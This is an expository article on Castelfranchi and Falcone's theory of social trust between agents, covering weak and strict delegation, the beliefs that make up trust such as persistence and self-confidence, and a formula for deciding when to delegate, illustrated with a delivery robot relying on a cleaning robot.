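# Castelfranchi's account of social trust between agents: delegation, persistence and self-confidence

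## Agents, intentions and delegated tasks

Castelfranchi's account of social trust is a theory of what it takes for one agent to trust another. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, of Italy's National Research Council in Rome, have developed it since the late 1990s with both social theory and software design in mind. An agent X (the trustor) trusts an agent Y (the trustee) with something that X wants done, and this trust consists mostly of X's beliefs about Y, roughly that Y can do it and that Y will. Two of these beliefs have drawn particular interest, namely that Y will not drop its intention halfway and that Y believes it is able to do the task. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) point out in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* that only an agent with goals and beliefs can trust, because trust concerns something the agent wants. The trustee can be simpler, even a tool.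 The trust counts as "social" when both sides have goals and beliefs.

In *Principles of Trust for MAS*, a 1998 conference paper, Castelfranchi and Falcone listed the mental ingredients of trust, connected them with delegation and derived a degree of trust from them. A book chapter followed in 2001. *Trust Theory* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2010) expanded the account to nearly four hundred pages, adding chapters on emotion, on contracts and institutions, and on a computer implementation. In *Trust*, a 2020 handbook chapter, Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that trust is too complex for a reductive definition. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2022) applied the theory to mixed societies of people and machines. *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (2025), a pilot study, tested whether four language models can judge the trust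 between two people from their conversation, using questions drawn from this theory.

### Multi-agent systems and BDI agents

The "MAS" in the 1998 title stands for multi-agent systems, computational systems in which several agents interact. The agents can be programs, robots, people or a mixture. Typically no agent has a full view of the situation or controls all the others. When a task is too large for one agent, an agent has to rely on another agent's action in its plan, so a designer needs a theory of when relying on it makes sense.

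Castelfranchi and Falcone use the belief, desire and intention (BDI) model of an agent. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, argued that these three components are needed in systems such as OASIS, an air-traffic management program then under test at Sydney airport. Such a system's beliefs are its best current picture of the world, which it has to store and update because it receives wind readings from only some aircraft, at some places and times. Its desires are the objectives it should accomplish, which it also has to represent and which can conflict, such as landing one flight at 19:00, landing another at 19:01 and keeping the runway as busy as possible.

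The world changes while a system is calculating and while it is acting. If the system chose afresh at every step, as decision theory recommends, deliberation would take up the time it needed for acting. If it ran each procedure to the end, as ordinary programs do, it would continue with plans that no longer fit the situation. Rao and Georgeff therefore stored the chosen course of action as a separate, third component of the system's state, the intention, which the system reconsiders only when something significant changes.

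None of this requires a mind in any rich sense. A belief in this design may be a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions. Saying that a robot believes a door is open means only that its stored picture of the building contains an open door.

Rao and Georgeff distinguish agents by the conditions under which they give up an intention. A blindly committed agent refuses any change in its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitment. A single-minded agent accepts new beliefs and abandons the intention if they count against it. An open-minded agent also abandons it if its desires change in a way that counts against it. This flexibility benefits the agent but makes it harder for others to rely on, because its present intention is a poorer guide to what it will do later.

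### Tasks and dependence

Falcone and Castelfranchi's 1999 paper, *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, defines the task that X delegates to Y as a pair, τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is the state of the world that the action brings about. It pairs the two because X cannot delegate an action without also delegating some result of it, or a result without also delegating at least one action that would produce it, possibly one X could not name. A delegation can therefore specify every elementary step ("close" delegation) or only the result ("open" delegation). Delegation to an autonomous Y always remains partly open, because Y at least has to monitor and adjust its own movements.

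An agent leaves tasks to others because its own powers run out. The 2022 paper describes an agent by its beliefs, goals, actions, plans and resources. An agent has the *power* to achieve τ, in a given context and at a given time, if it has the abilities and resources to do so with a high probability of success. X then depends on Y for τ when X lacks that power and Y has it:

ObjDep(X, Y, τ) = LoPow(X, τ) ∧ Pow(Y, τ)

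This is objective dependence, and it holds whether or not anybody has noticed it. X bases its decisions on the dependence it believes in, and that belief can be wrong. X may wait for help it does not need, or fail to see that another agent could solve its problem.

Dependence can be strong, where X needs Y, or weak, where X could do without Y but is better off relying on it. In their 1999 paper, Falcone and Castelfranchi expected strong dependence to matter more for software agents. They thought people would use agents partly to escape boring work, but mainly because the agent on the spot has up-to-date local knowledge, expertise, quick reactions or physical skills that the user lacks. A later formal treatment, *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (2019), formalises strong dependence as Y's ability to control the probability of the outcome. Weak dependence is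 harder to formalise because "better off" presupposes a measure of X's well-being, which the modeller has to supply, for instance as a schedule of rewards.

### Weak delegation, and two robots

In the everyday sense, delegating a task involves asking someone to do it. Falcone and Castelfranchi start from something thinner. In *weak delegation* X builds into its own plan an action that Y is going to perform anyway, with no request, no influence and no agreement. Their 1999 definition has these conditions, with the letters X and Y put in place of theirs:

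- (a) Achieving τ is a goal of X.
- (b) X believes that another agent, Y, has the power to achieve τ.
- (c) X believes that Y will achieve τ in time.
- (c-bis) If Y is a cognitive agent, X believes that Y intends to achieve τ in time.
- (d) X prefers to achieve τ through Y.
- (e) X has the goal of achieving τ through Y.
- (f) X has the goal, for as long as (e) holds, of not achieving τ itself.

A delivery robot, X, has to take a parcel across an office building at night, from the loading bay to a laboratory on the far side. The short route leads through several heavy doors, which X can't open because it has no arm. A cleaning robot, Y, opens these doors on its nightly round and leaves them open while the floors dry. X has a log of Y's past rounds and plans its route through the doors that Y opens. Y has not agreed to this and may not know that X exists. For any one door, α is Y opening it,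 and g is the door being open when X arrives, say at 2:15 a.m.

X has the goal in (a) only because of the parcel and has no interest in clean floors. If someone cancels the delivery, X no longer has the goal and the delegation ends, even though nothing has changed for Y.

Condition (b) concerns what Y is able to do in this corridor tonight. Y's arm must fit the handle, and its battery must last until it reaches the corridor. Because power depends on context, X can be right about the arm but still wrong about (b), for example if someone has left a trolley against the door.

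Y's ability to open the door is of little use to X if Y opens it too late, so (c) adds a prediction with a deadline. If Y were a timer on a motorised door, X could stop at (c), and a log of past openings might be all the evidence it needed. But Y is a BDI agent and opens doors because it intends to, so (c-bis) also requires X to have a belief about Y's intention. Y intends to open the door at about ten past two to reach the floor behind it. It cannot intend to open the door "in time" for X, because it doesn't know that X has a deadline. X therefore has to believe that Y intends to open the door at a time early enough to meet X's deadline, but (c-bis) doesn't require Y to intend anything for X's sake.

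A footnote in the 1999 paper ties "prefers" in (d) to X's belief that it depends on Y, either for τ itself or for some broader goal that includes τ. The footnote allows both because the degree of dependence can differ. In the robot example, X depends strongly on Y to get a door open, but may depend on Y only weakly to get the parcel delivered if there is a longer route through the courtyard, where the doors are automatic. If believing oneself dependent on Y includes believing that Y has the power one lacks, as in the 2022 definition, then (d) already contains (b).

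Falcone and Castelfranchi call conditions (a) to (d) the "potential for relying on" Y, and identify this with X's trust. They don't mention (c-bis) separately, but it belongs with these conditions because it only spells out what (c) involves when Y has intentions. Condition (a) is a goal, not a belief, so trust on this account is always for something X wants. A robot with the same opinion of Y but no parcel to deliver would not yet trust Y with the doors.

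So far X has decided nothing. It could hold all of these attitudes and still go through the courtyard, perhaps because the parcel is too urgent to take the risk. Conditions (e) and (f) make up the "decision to rely on" Y. Under (e), X's plan includes a step that Y will carry out, and X times its own arrival accordingly. Under (f), X leaves that step to Y. This makes no difference to a robot without an arm, but if X had one, it would leave alone a handle it could turn. Condition (f) applies only while X has the goal in (e). If X detects Y sitting at its charger at two o'clock, X loses the belief in (c) and gives up the goal in (e), so (f) no longer stops it from turning the handle itself.

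All of these conditions describe X. They mention Y only as the object of X's beliefs and goals, which is why Falcone and Castelfranchi say that a delegation can exist in one agent's mind alone. So Y can let X down without doing anything wrong. If the cleaning robot skips a corridor, X has made a bad prediction, but the robot hasn't broken a promise. X should keep what the 1999 paper calls the control of the task, which means checking that the result holds, and should look at each door before driving at it.

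### Stronger kinds of delegation, and an objection

Strict delegation (also called "strong" delegation in later texts) is based on an explicit agreement in which Y knows that X is relying on it, accepts the task and commits itself to X. Y *adopts* the task, which means it takes on the goal because it is X's goal. The cleaning robot, by contrast, would open the same doors even if X had never been built.

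Later texts add a "mild" kind of delegation between the other two. *Delegation and mental states* (Troquard, Castelfranchi and colleagues, 2006) lists all three but formalises a simpler contrast between passive and active delegation. Gabriela delegates passively when she expects her flatmate to clean the bathroom, and actively when she forces her to. Robot X could delegate mildly by parking where robot Y's obstacle avoidance will turn Y towards the right door, since this influences Y without any agreement.

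Their logic of the passive case differs from the 1999 list. X delegates a result passively if it does not believe the result already holds, prefers that Y bring it about, and thinks it *possible* that Y will do so whatever X does now. That last condition is much weaker than (c). A delivery robot that gave Y one chance in twenty of opening the door would meet it, but it would be odd to say that this robot trusts Y with the door. The logic does imply something close to (f) without needing a separate condition. Troquard and colleagues define intention so that X intends a result only if X believes it will not come about without X's own intervention. An agent therefore cannot passively delegate a result and intend it at the same time.

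By the definition in Longin and Nguyen's *Delegation as a communicative act* (2009), the delivery robot does not delegate. They define delegation as an act of communication that aims to get the hearer to do something. X must rely on Y, but must also intend to let Y know this, and must give Y a new permission or, in the stronger form, a new obligation. In their example, a mechanic may not touch a car until its owner delegates the repair. The delivery robot sends no message, and Y was already free to open the doors.

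Longin and Nguyen's use of the word seems more natural for delegation inside a firm, where it matters who may do what. But much of the dispute is verbal. Their first condition, that X intends Y to act so that X's goal comes about, is very close to (e), and they call it reliance. The thinner notion is more useful for studying trust, which Castelfranchi and Falcone describe as the mental counterpart of delegation. A car owner who doubts the mechanic's goodwill can fall back on their agreement, but the delivery robot has none, so whether it gets through the doors depends on how good its beliefs about Y are.

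## The beliefs that make up trust, including persistence and self-confidence

When the delivery robot plans a route through doors that only the cleaning robot can open, its trust consists mostly of what it believes about that robot. Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that a trustor needs something like a theory of the trustee's mind, and that its estimate of the chances comes out of this theory. Their 2000 paper breaks the theory down into seven beliefs. With α for Y's action and g for the result X wants, X believes the following:

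1. Competence: Y is able to do α and produce g, so Y is useful for X's goal.
2. Disposition: Y will actually do α.
3. Dependence: X needs Y for g, or is at least better off relying on Y than not.
4. Fulfilment: g will come about, in this case thanks to Y.
5. Willingness: Y has decided to do α and intends to do it.
6. Persistence: Y is stable enough in this intention to carry it through.
7. Self-confidence: Y knows that it can do α.

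These seven beliefs are not independent of one another. The belief about disposition is a prediction, and beliefs about willingness and persistence are grounds for it when Y is an agent that acts on intentions. The belief about dependence is as much about X's situation as about Y.

### What goes wrong when a belief is false

Suppose X plans its route at 1:30. Y normally opens the door at 2:10, and X will arrive at 2:15.

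That afternoon somebody replaced the lever handle with a round knob, and Y's gripper slips on it. Y turns up on time and tries, but X still finds the door shut, because X was right about Y's intentions and wrong about Y's competence. If instead Y's round leaves out this corridor on Fridays, Y is able to open the door but isn't going to, so X was wrong about Y's disposition.

A false belief about willingness can go unnoticed for months. Suppose X's log records only where Y was and when the door opened. Y stops at the door every night and the door opens, so X concludes that Y intends to open it. Y is actually stopping to empty its tank, and a night guard opens the door while passing. X can get through the door every night until the guard goes on holiday.

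If X is wrong to believe that it depends on help, the door may still open as planned, but X will have waited unnecessarily. For example, if someone fitted an automatic opener last week, X could have gone through at twenty to two instead of waiting half an hour for help.

Fulfilment can fail even if Y does everything X trusted it to do. For example, Y opens the door at ten past two, but the guard shuts it two minutes later. Conversely, X might know from its log that the door is always open at a quarter past two but have no idea who or what opens it. Castelfranchi and Falcone would say that X trusts *that* the door will be open, without trusting anyone to open it. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* keeps competence and disposition in its formal model but leaves out the fulfilment belief.

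### Persistence

At half past one, X bases its plan on Y's current intention, which Y won't act on for another forty minutes. X therefore needs the persistence belief, which is the belief that Y will keep that intention until then. In this case the belief has to extend five minutes further, because X also needs Y to leave the door open until X is through.

According to Castelfranchi and Falcone, Y's intention would be unreliable if Y had serious conflicts about α, which could lead it to change its mind, or if Y's character made it unpredictable. They mention both in one sentence, but X would need different evidence to detect each.

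A conflict is the easiest to predict. At two o'clock somebody reports a coffee spill in the lobby, and Y has enough battery to clean the lobby or X's corridor, but not both. Y still judges, correctly, that the corridor needs cleaning, but it ranks the lobby higher. If X had access to Y's task list and ranking rule, it could predict the outcome as soon as the report came in.

In the 2000 paper, a change of mind results from a conflict. But Y can also change its mind without any rival goal, because it learns something. If Y learns at two o'clock that the day staff have already mopped the corridor, it no longer has a reason to open the door. To predict this, X would have to know why Y opens the door, which a log of past openings doesn't include. X is especially exposed to such changes in weak delegation, because Y's reason has nothing to do with X. If Y had agreed to open the door for the parcel,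 the mopped floor would make no difference.

If Y's character is unpredictable, X could know all of Y's goals and reasons and still guess wrong about what Y will do. Y's software might pick the next room at random from those that need cleaning, or recalculate the whole round whenever a sensor reading shifts slightly. X can then rely only on a long record of how often Y finishes what it starts.

Falcone and Firozabadi (1999), in *The challenge of trust*, summarise a talk that Castelfranchi and Falcone gave at a workshop in 1998. In that summary, the persistence belief is that Y has no conflicts with g, whereas in the 2000 paper it is that Y has no conflicts about α. A conflict with g can cause a different kind of failure. The coffee spill is a conflict about α, and it keeps Y from opening the door at all. A rule that fire doors may stand open for only two minutes conflicts with g. Under such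 a rule, Y would open the door at ten past two, as it intended, but close it before X arrives.

How stable Y's intention must be depends on the task. X needs it to survive whatever is likely to happen between half past one and a quarter past two. X does not need the blind commitment that Rao and Georgeff describe, which would keep a robot opening doors even in a burning building. The same Y might not be stable enough for a job that takes three weeks.

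### Does an intention already include persistence?

X may not need a separate belief that Y will persist. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that an intention, unlike a mere desire, is a kind of commitment. It settles a question that the agent then doesn't reopen without reason. If he is right, anyone who believes that Y intends to open the door already believes that Y will, within limits, stick to that intention.

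In 1990 Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned Bratman's theory into a logic, and their definition makes the objection sharper. As Troquard and colleagues set it out, the definition starts from a persistent goal:

PGoal(Y, φ) = AGoal(Y, φ) ∧ [(Bel(Y, φ) ∨ Bel(Y, G¬φ)) Before ¬Pref(Y, Fφ)]

Here φ is some result, F means "eventually", G means "from now on", and Bel and Pref stand for what Y believes and prefers. AGoal(Y, φ) means that Y prefers futures in which φ comes about and believes that φ does not hold yet. The part in square brackets means that Y will not stop preferring such futures until Y believes that φ has come about or never will. Y intends φ if φ is a persistent goal of Y's and, in every future Y prefers, some action of Y's own brings φ about. If this is what "intends" means, the persistence belief adds nothing to the willingness belief.

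Adopting the definition doesn't help X much, though. At half past one, X may be able to find out that Y has scheduled the door, but X doesn't know whether the door will still be on Y's schedule at ten past two. If "intends" means both having the door scheduled now and keeping it scheduled, X can no longer be sure that Y intends anything, and its doubt about persistence becomes a doubt about willingness. Separate beliefs about willingness and persistence are more useful here because X has different evidence about Y's present state and about Y's future.

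Y can let X down even if Y has an intention in Cohen and Levesque's sense. Y may give up a persistent goal when it comes to believe that the result is impossible, and that belief can be wrong. If Y mistakes a shadow across the door for a barrier, it can give up the intention and still satisfy the definition. Bratman's commitments are looser still, since they resist reconsideration without ruling it out. Rao and Georgeff's open-minded agent gives up an intention when its desires change. Cohen and Levesque's definition implies that such an agent never had the intention, which seems wrong.

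Castelfranchi has also used a definition of intention that leaves out persistence. In the logic he developed with Troquard and colleagues, Y's intention depends only on what Y prefers and believes now, including the belief that its own intervention is needed.

Troquard and colleagues had a different reason for changing the definition. Someone going to a shoe shop on Saturday might have the persistent goal that the whole weekend be sunny. In every future this person prefers, it is sunny after something they do (going to the shop), so by Cohen and Levesque's definition they intend the sunshine. Troquard and colleagues find this unacceptable, because nobody can intend what they take to be independent of them. The goal of a sunny weekend persists without being an intention, so persistence can't be what turns a goal into an intention.

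There is one case in which the objection is simply right. Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, in *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, which Castelfranchi co-wrote, define what they call occurrent trust, meaning trust that Y will act here and now:

OccTrust(X, Y, α, φ) = OccGoal(X, φ) ∧ Bel(X, OccCap(Y, α)) ∧ Bel(X, OccPower(Y, α, φ)) ∧ Bel(X, OccIntends(Y, α))

X has the goal φ and believes that Y is capable of α, that φ will hold once Y has done α, and that Y intends to do α next. The intention and the capability together imply that Y will do α, or at least try. The formula contains no persistence belief and doesn't need one, because Y has no time to drop the intention before acting.

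Herzig and colleagues define dispositional trust for longer stretches of time. X believes that, from now on, Y will intend to do α whenever certain conditions hold. In their example the trustee is a seller, and the conditions might be that the buyer has ordered the product, has paid for it and can prove it. They call these conditions the most delicate part of the definition to specify, because an agent can have many sufficient reasons to act.

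This suits the cleaning robot rather well, since Y may decide about each door only on reaching it. If so, Y has no intention at half past one that could persist, and X needs to believe that Y will form the intention again tonight. The willingness belief in the 2000 paper doesn't cover this case because it requires Y to have already decided.

### Self-confidence

X's competence belief is that Y is able to do α, written Bel(X, Can(Y, α)). X's self-confidence belief is that Y believes it is able to do α, written Bel(X, Bel(Y, Can(Y, α))). X can be right about one and wrong about the other.

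Suppose Y failed to open a door a month ago and marked it on its map as too heavy. A technician has since fitted a stronger motor, and X has read the maintenance record, but nobody has cleared the mark. X correctly believes that Y can open the door, but Y doesn't believe this and skips it on its round, so X waits there for nothing.

Castelfranchi and Falcone justify the belief in one line: "It is difficult to trust someone who does not trust himself!" They don't explain the difficulty there, but the logic of intention suggests how self-doubt could get in the way. Troquard and colleagues include this axiom in their logic:

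Bel(Y, φ) → Pref(Y, φ)

The futures that Y "prefers" here are only a selection from those it considers possible, so whatever Y believes holds in all of them. Suppose Y believes that no action of its own will ever open the door. By the axiom, no action of Y's opens the door in any future that Y prefers. But by Cohen and Levesque's definition, Y intends to open the door only if, in every future Y prefers, some action of Y's does open it. Y therefore cannot form the intention while it holds that belief.

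Y can still want the door open, and even hold this as a persistent goal, because the guard might open it. Self-doubt removes only Y's intention to open the door personally. This is a problem for X, whose plan depends on Y doing so.

The same thing can happen to an intention that Y already has. At half past one, X correctly believes that Y intends to open the heavy door and thinks it can. Y still thinks so when it sets off at two o'clock. Then its motor strains on a lighter door, and Y concludes that the heavy one will be too much for it. By five past two it has dropped the intention. X was wrong to expect Y to persist, and Y gave up because it changed its opinion of its own ability.

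All this concerns an agent that believes it will fail. A robot that is merely doubtful, and gives itself an even chance, can consistently intend to try. So if X knows that Y intends to open the door, it can infer that Y doesn't believe it will fail, but not that Y believes itself able. The self-confidence belief therefore adds something to the willingness belief. How useful this addition is to X depends on how Y handles doubtful tasks. One robot will try the handle even when it is unsure, while another will skip any door that it doesn't expect to open nine times in ten.

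The wording of the 2000 paper causes a small problem, because it requires X to believe that Y *knows* it can do α, and one can only know what is true. Taken strictly, this means that anyone who holds the self-confidence belief must also hold the competence belief, so the competence belief would not need to be listed separately. If "believes" replaces "knows", X can hold one belief without the other, as in the case of the outdated map. Castelfranchi and Falcone probably meant "believes", since they go on to describe Y as self-confident.

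Herzig and colleagues make a similar point. They remark that an agent doesn't really have the power to achieve a result unless it is aware of its opportunity. A thief, for example, has to know a safe's combination to have the power to open it. A thief without the combination doesn't know which action would work, whereas Y knows how to use a door handle but believes itself too weak. Still, neither is likely to use an ability it doesn't know it has. Herzig and colleagues say that a definition of power should include this awareness, though they leave it out of their own.

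### Doubters who succeed and overconfident agents who fail

Y's self-confidence seems neither necessary nor sufficient for X to get what it wants, since people often succeed at things they doubted they could do and fail at things they were sure of. *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals* (2014), a work on the theory of promises, describes cases of both kinds. An agent may be honestly convinced that it will deliver, while others who know more about its abilities and the job rightly trust it less. An agent may also be less sure of its ability than most of the agents around it are. If some of them have promised to use a promise that it might make, it may even feel deceived, because it thinks they should have known that such a promise would lack credibility.

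*Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals* also distinguishes self-trust from self-confidence. An agent that considers itself unable to do one particular thing may have very low self-trust about it without having low self-confidence. Self-confidence there is presumably more general, closer to a character trait. In these terms, the belief Castelfranchi and Falcone describe is about self-trust, because it concerns Y's view of one action.

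Overconfidence is not much of a problem for the account, because trust also requires X to believe that Y is competent. If Y is certain that it can turn the round knob and then can't, X was wrong about Y's competence. Overconfidence is more serious when X's only evidence of Y's ability is Y's own confidence, because a single error by Y then makes two of X's beliefs unreliable.

An agent that doubts itself is a harder case. Suppose Y thinks it has a 40% chance of opening a heavy door, but tries every night and succeeds on 90% of nights. X knows both Y's record and its low estimate. X has good reason to plan its route through that door, even though X does not think Y believes it can open it.

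Castelfranchi and Falcone could reply that they only said such an agent is difficult to trust. But they also say that X "should" hold the belief, and it is hard to see why in this example.

 

A better reply is that self-confidence matters because an agent that doubts itself is usually less likely to form an intention and more likely to give it up. Here X already has good evidence that Y will form the intention and keep to it, so X doesn't need the belief that Y is self-confident. Castelfranchi and Falcone's own formula for the degree of trust fits this reading, since it has a factor for persistence but none for self-confidence. The objection succeeds if self-confidence is meant as a condition on every case of trust, but self-confidence is still evidence about whether Y will start and finish.

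X might even prefer a trustee that judges its own abilities accurately, even when that means having low self-confidence. A cleaning robot that detects wear in its motor can tell X that it will skip the heavy door, so that X can clean the courtyard. In *Robot's Self-Trust as Precondition for being a Good Collaborator*, Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2021) apply this idea to a robot that has to perceive and model its user, and that learns how far to trust its own predictions in doing so. They designed a simulated experiment to demonstrate that such a robot can keep its user highly satisfied even as these abilities progressively degrade.

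### How the classification changed

Castelfranchi and Falcone have arranged the beliefs in several ways. The 1998 workshop talk, as Falcone and Firozabadi summarise it, also has seven ingredients, but they include X's goal and omit the fulfilment belief. Competence, disposition and dependence apply to any trustee. For an object, disposition means only being accessible and effective. When the trustee has intentions, beliefs about its willingness, persistence and self-confidence make the disposition belief more specific.

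In their 2000 paper, Castelfranchi and Falcone list the seven beliefs without grouping them. By 2002 they had put willingness and persistence under disposition, and self-confidence under ability. Only self-confidence had moved since 1998, from the beliefs about what Y will do to the beliefs about what Y can do. In places, they had already paired self-confidence with ability in the 2000 paper. They mention training as a way to improve someone's ability and self-confidence, and they advise a trustor who wants to trust a contractor more to work on either the contractor's motivation and disposition or the contractor's competence and self-confidence.

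Both positions have merit. Y's belief is about its ability, and practice often improves both an ability and the agent's confidence in it. But in the case of the outdated map, Y had the ability and formed no intention, which supports the 1998 arrangement. Someone who classed the fault as one of ability might fit Y with another motor when it only needs a corrected map.

The beliefs about persistence and self-confidence are only loosely connected with weak delegation. In Falcone and Firozabadi's summary, they apply because the trustee has intentions, and they are not tied to any particular kind of delegation. The 1998 conference paper by Castelfranchi and Falcone covers cases ranging from reliance on objects and tools to social trust based on morality and reputation. The connection comes from the 1999 definition of weak delegation, which requires X to believe that a cognitive Y intends to achieve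 the task in time. This already calls for persistence, since an intention that lapses too early won't achieve the task in time. Self-confidence is less directly connected, because its role is to help the intention form and last.

InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes a passage from the 2001 chapter about a stronger form of social trust, in which X feels that Y is benevolent or intends to adopt X's goals and interests. This feeling supports X's belief that Y will do it no harm. The delivery robot trusts Y without this feeling. Y has no goodwill towards the robot, which needs none as long as Y's own intention lasts. Persistence and self-confidence therefore probably matter more in weak delegation.

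Several later papers that use the theory include only two beliefs. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* uses competence and disposition, and describes disposition as a belief that the other agent is willing. In *Assessing Artificial Trust in Human-Agent Teams*, Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker study how an artificial agent might judge its human teammates. They treat the agent's trust as beliefs about a teammate's competence and willingness, and look for the internal factors in the human that explain these. *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* also uses competence and willingness, but its definition of willingness includes acting in the trustor's best interest. This is a stronger condition than any in the 2000 paper, and the cleaning robot wouldn't meet it.

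Two beliefs are easier to measure than seven, and a broad notion of willingness may include persistence without naming it. But two beliefs are less useful when X wants to know what to do about a closed door. A robot that never planned to open it, a robot that left for the coffee spill and a robot with an outdated map would all count as unwilling, although the first needs a new schedule, the second a different ranking of tasks and the third a corrected map.

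### Internal and external trust

X's beliefs about competence, disposition, willingness, persistence and self-confidence all concern Y itself. Castelfranchi and Falcone call this part of trust internal, and it covers both Y's abilities and motives. External trust concerns the circumstances, meaning opportunities, obstacles and interference. Here X believes that no trolley stands against the door and that no guard will shut it early. The fulfilment belief depends on both parts, since Y has to open the door and the door has to stay open.

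Suppose X believes the east door and the west door each have a six in ten chance of being open when it arrives. Y often fails to open the east door. Y always opens the west door, but the guard often shuts it again. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that a trustor may rely on Y in one case and not the other, even though the overall risk is the same. One person says "I completely trust him but he cannot succeed", while another finds the task easy but doesn't trust the man enough. They attribute this to different heuristics and personalities. If X can only choose a door, it is hard to see why the source of the risk should matter to it.

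The difference matters if X, or the people who run the building, can intervene. For the west door they could put up a notice for the guard, but for the east door they would have to change something about Y. Castelfranchi and Falcone say more generally that problems with the circumstances call for guarantees, rules, infrastructure and attempts to prevent interference, while problems with the trustee call for work on its motivation, beliefs, competence or self-confidence. One can't tell from a single number for the chance of success which of these to try.

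The boundary between the two kinds of trust isn't always sharp. A coffee spill is an event in the building, but it affects X only through how Y ranks its tasks. Castelfranchi and Falcone accept that each kind of trust influences the other. Someone who trusts Y's abilities also trusts Y to notice obstacles, deal with them and create opportunities. A trustor who looks closely at the circumstances may decide that Y can't cope with them.

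Herzig and colleagues divide internal from external factors differently, counting intention as internal and capability and power as external. This follows fairly naturally from their definitions, since in their logic Y is capable of α if it can execute α here and now, which depends on the handle and the trolley as well as on Y's arm. The 2000 paper treats competence as a quality of Y and therefore as internal. This fits better with the later decision to put self-confidence under ability, since Y's beliefs about itself can hardly be part of its surroundings.

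According to Falcone and Firozabadi, the main remark after Castelfranchi and Falcone's talk at the 1998 workshop was that people don't trust the agents they delegate to and want a contract to protect them. Castelfranchi and Falcone answered that a contract brings in a more complex kind of trust, with three parties. X trusts an authority to check on Y and punish it if necessary. X also trusts Y to do what it promised, whether out of honesty, respect for the authority or fear of it.

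In the 2000 paper they add that the two kinds of trust can partly make up for each other. X needs less trust in Y in safe and reliable surroundings, and if X trusts Y strongly, it can accept a riskier environment with less monitoring. They argue that surveillance or a contract cannot replace trust, because X then has trust of another kind. A building rule against closing the doors before three o'clock would protect the delivery robot from the guard, but would not stop Y from leaving for the lobby.

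## How the beliefs combine into a decision to delegate

At half past one the delivery robot, X, has to choose between the corridor and the courtyard. It may think that Y is very able but rather unreliable, and it has to turn such beliefs into a choice. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's 2000 account, X does this in two steps. It first works out a degree of trust, a number between 0 and 1, from how strongly it holds its beliefs. It then decides whether that degree is high enough, given what it could lose. The degree can take any value in that range, but X must either delegate or not.

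### The degree of trust

The formula multiplies three factors, and the last of them is itself a product of two:

DoT(X, Y, τ) = DoC(X, Opp(Y, α, g)) × DoC(X, Ability(Y, α)) × DoC(X, WillDo(Y, α, g))

DoC(X, WillDo(Y, α, g)) = DoC(X, Intend(Y, α, g)) × DoC(X, Persist(Y, α, g))

DoT is the degree of trust. DoC, the "degree of credibility", is the strength of one of X's beliefs, so every factor describes X's opinion and none of them measures Y directly. Suppose that X's beliefs have these strengths at half past one:

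- Opportunity, 0.9: circumstances will let Y open the door, and the door will stay open until X is through.
- Ability, 0.9: Y is able to open the door.
- Intention, 0.95: Y intends to open it at about ten past two.
- Persistence, 0.7: Y will keep that intention until it has acted on it.

The degree of trust is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.54. X holds each belief fairly firmly, but the result is only slightly above one half because all four conditions have to hold. A product of numbers between 0 and 1 is never larger than its smallest factor, so if X were sure that Y had no arm, the degree of trust would drop to zero however keen Y was to open the door.

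Three of the seven beliefs don't appear as factors. The fulfilment belief is roughly what the whole product estimates. The dependence belief concerns X's alternatives and is used later, when X decides whether to delegate. The self-confidence belief is missing altogether.

Suppose that another cleaning robot, Z, works on the west side of the building. X rates Z's ability at only 0.663 but its persistence at 0.95, and the other two factors are the same as for Y. X's degree of trust in Z is also about 0.54, but Y's weakness is that it gets called away, while Z's is a worn gripper. If the building's staff changed how Y ranks its tasks and raised its persistence to 0.95, X's trust in Y would rise to 0.73. A new gripper that raised Z's ability to 0.9 would also raise X's trust in Z to 0.73. If the remedies were swapped, even a perfect gripper would raise trust in Y only to 0.60, and perfect persistence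 would raise trust in Z only to 0.57. The staff couldn't tell from the 0.54 alone which remedy each robot needs.

The separate factors also matter when one agent wants to adopt another's trust in a third. In *Transitivity in Trust*, Falcone and Castelfranchi imagine that John trusts Mary to organise scientific meetings and that Mary trusts Peter to do the same. John can adopt Mary's opinion of Peter's ability if she is a good judge of organisers. Her opinion of Peter's willingness is harder to adopt, because Peter may work hard for Mary out of friendship and have no such reason to work hard for John. If Peter does it for money, John can give him the same motive by hiring him. By this reasoning, X could safely pass its whole estimate of Y to a second delivery robot, because Y's reasons for opening doors have nothing to do with either robot.

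### When the degree is high enough

In the simplest version, X delegates if the degree of trust exceeds a threshold σ. Falcone and Castelfranchi give an example in which the threshold is 0.55 and a degree of trust of 0.6 is just sufficient. At 0.54, X does not delegate and goes through the courtyard. Falcone and Castelfranchi let σ depend only on the trustor's character, such as whether it is prudent or reckless, and leave out the value of the goal. They acknowledge that this is a strong simplification.

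The 2000 paper brings in the stakes. There the degree is right for delegating if the risk that X accepts in case of failure is smaller than the utility it expects in case of success. If p is the degree of trust, U the value of success and D the damage from failure, one way of writing this is:

p × U > (1 − p) × D

If a timely delivery is worth 10 to X and getting stuck at a closed door does 8 in damage, the left side is 5.4 and the right side is about 3.7. Considered alone, the corridor is worth taking, with a net value of about 1.7. X can also use the courtyard, which gets the parcel there late but for certain. If a late delivery is worth 4, the courtyard is the better choice. Castelfranchi and Falcone note that the full equation has to include such alternatives.

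With these values, the corridor becomes the better choice once the degree of trust passes two thirds, which it would if Y were more persistent. If someone locked the courtyard gate and X's only other option was to stay put, the threshold would fall to 0.44, although X would be no more reckless than before. So a threshold based only on X's character works while the stakes and alternatives stay the same, but will mislead X when they change.

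Castelfranchi and Falcone add a separate limit on acceptable damage. If failure would cause more damage than this limit allows, X should refuse the risk, however unlikely the failure and however large the payoff. For example, the parcel might hold an irreplaceable tissue sample that would thaw if X got stuck. They think artificial decision makers, like people, should have such a limit.

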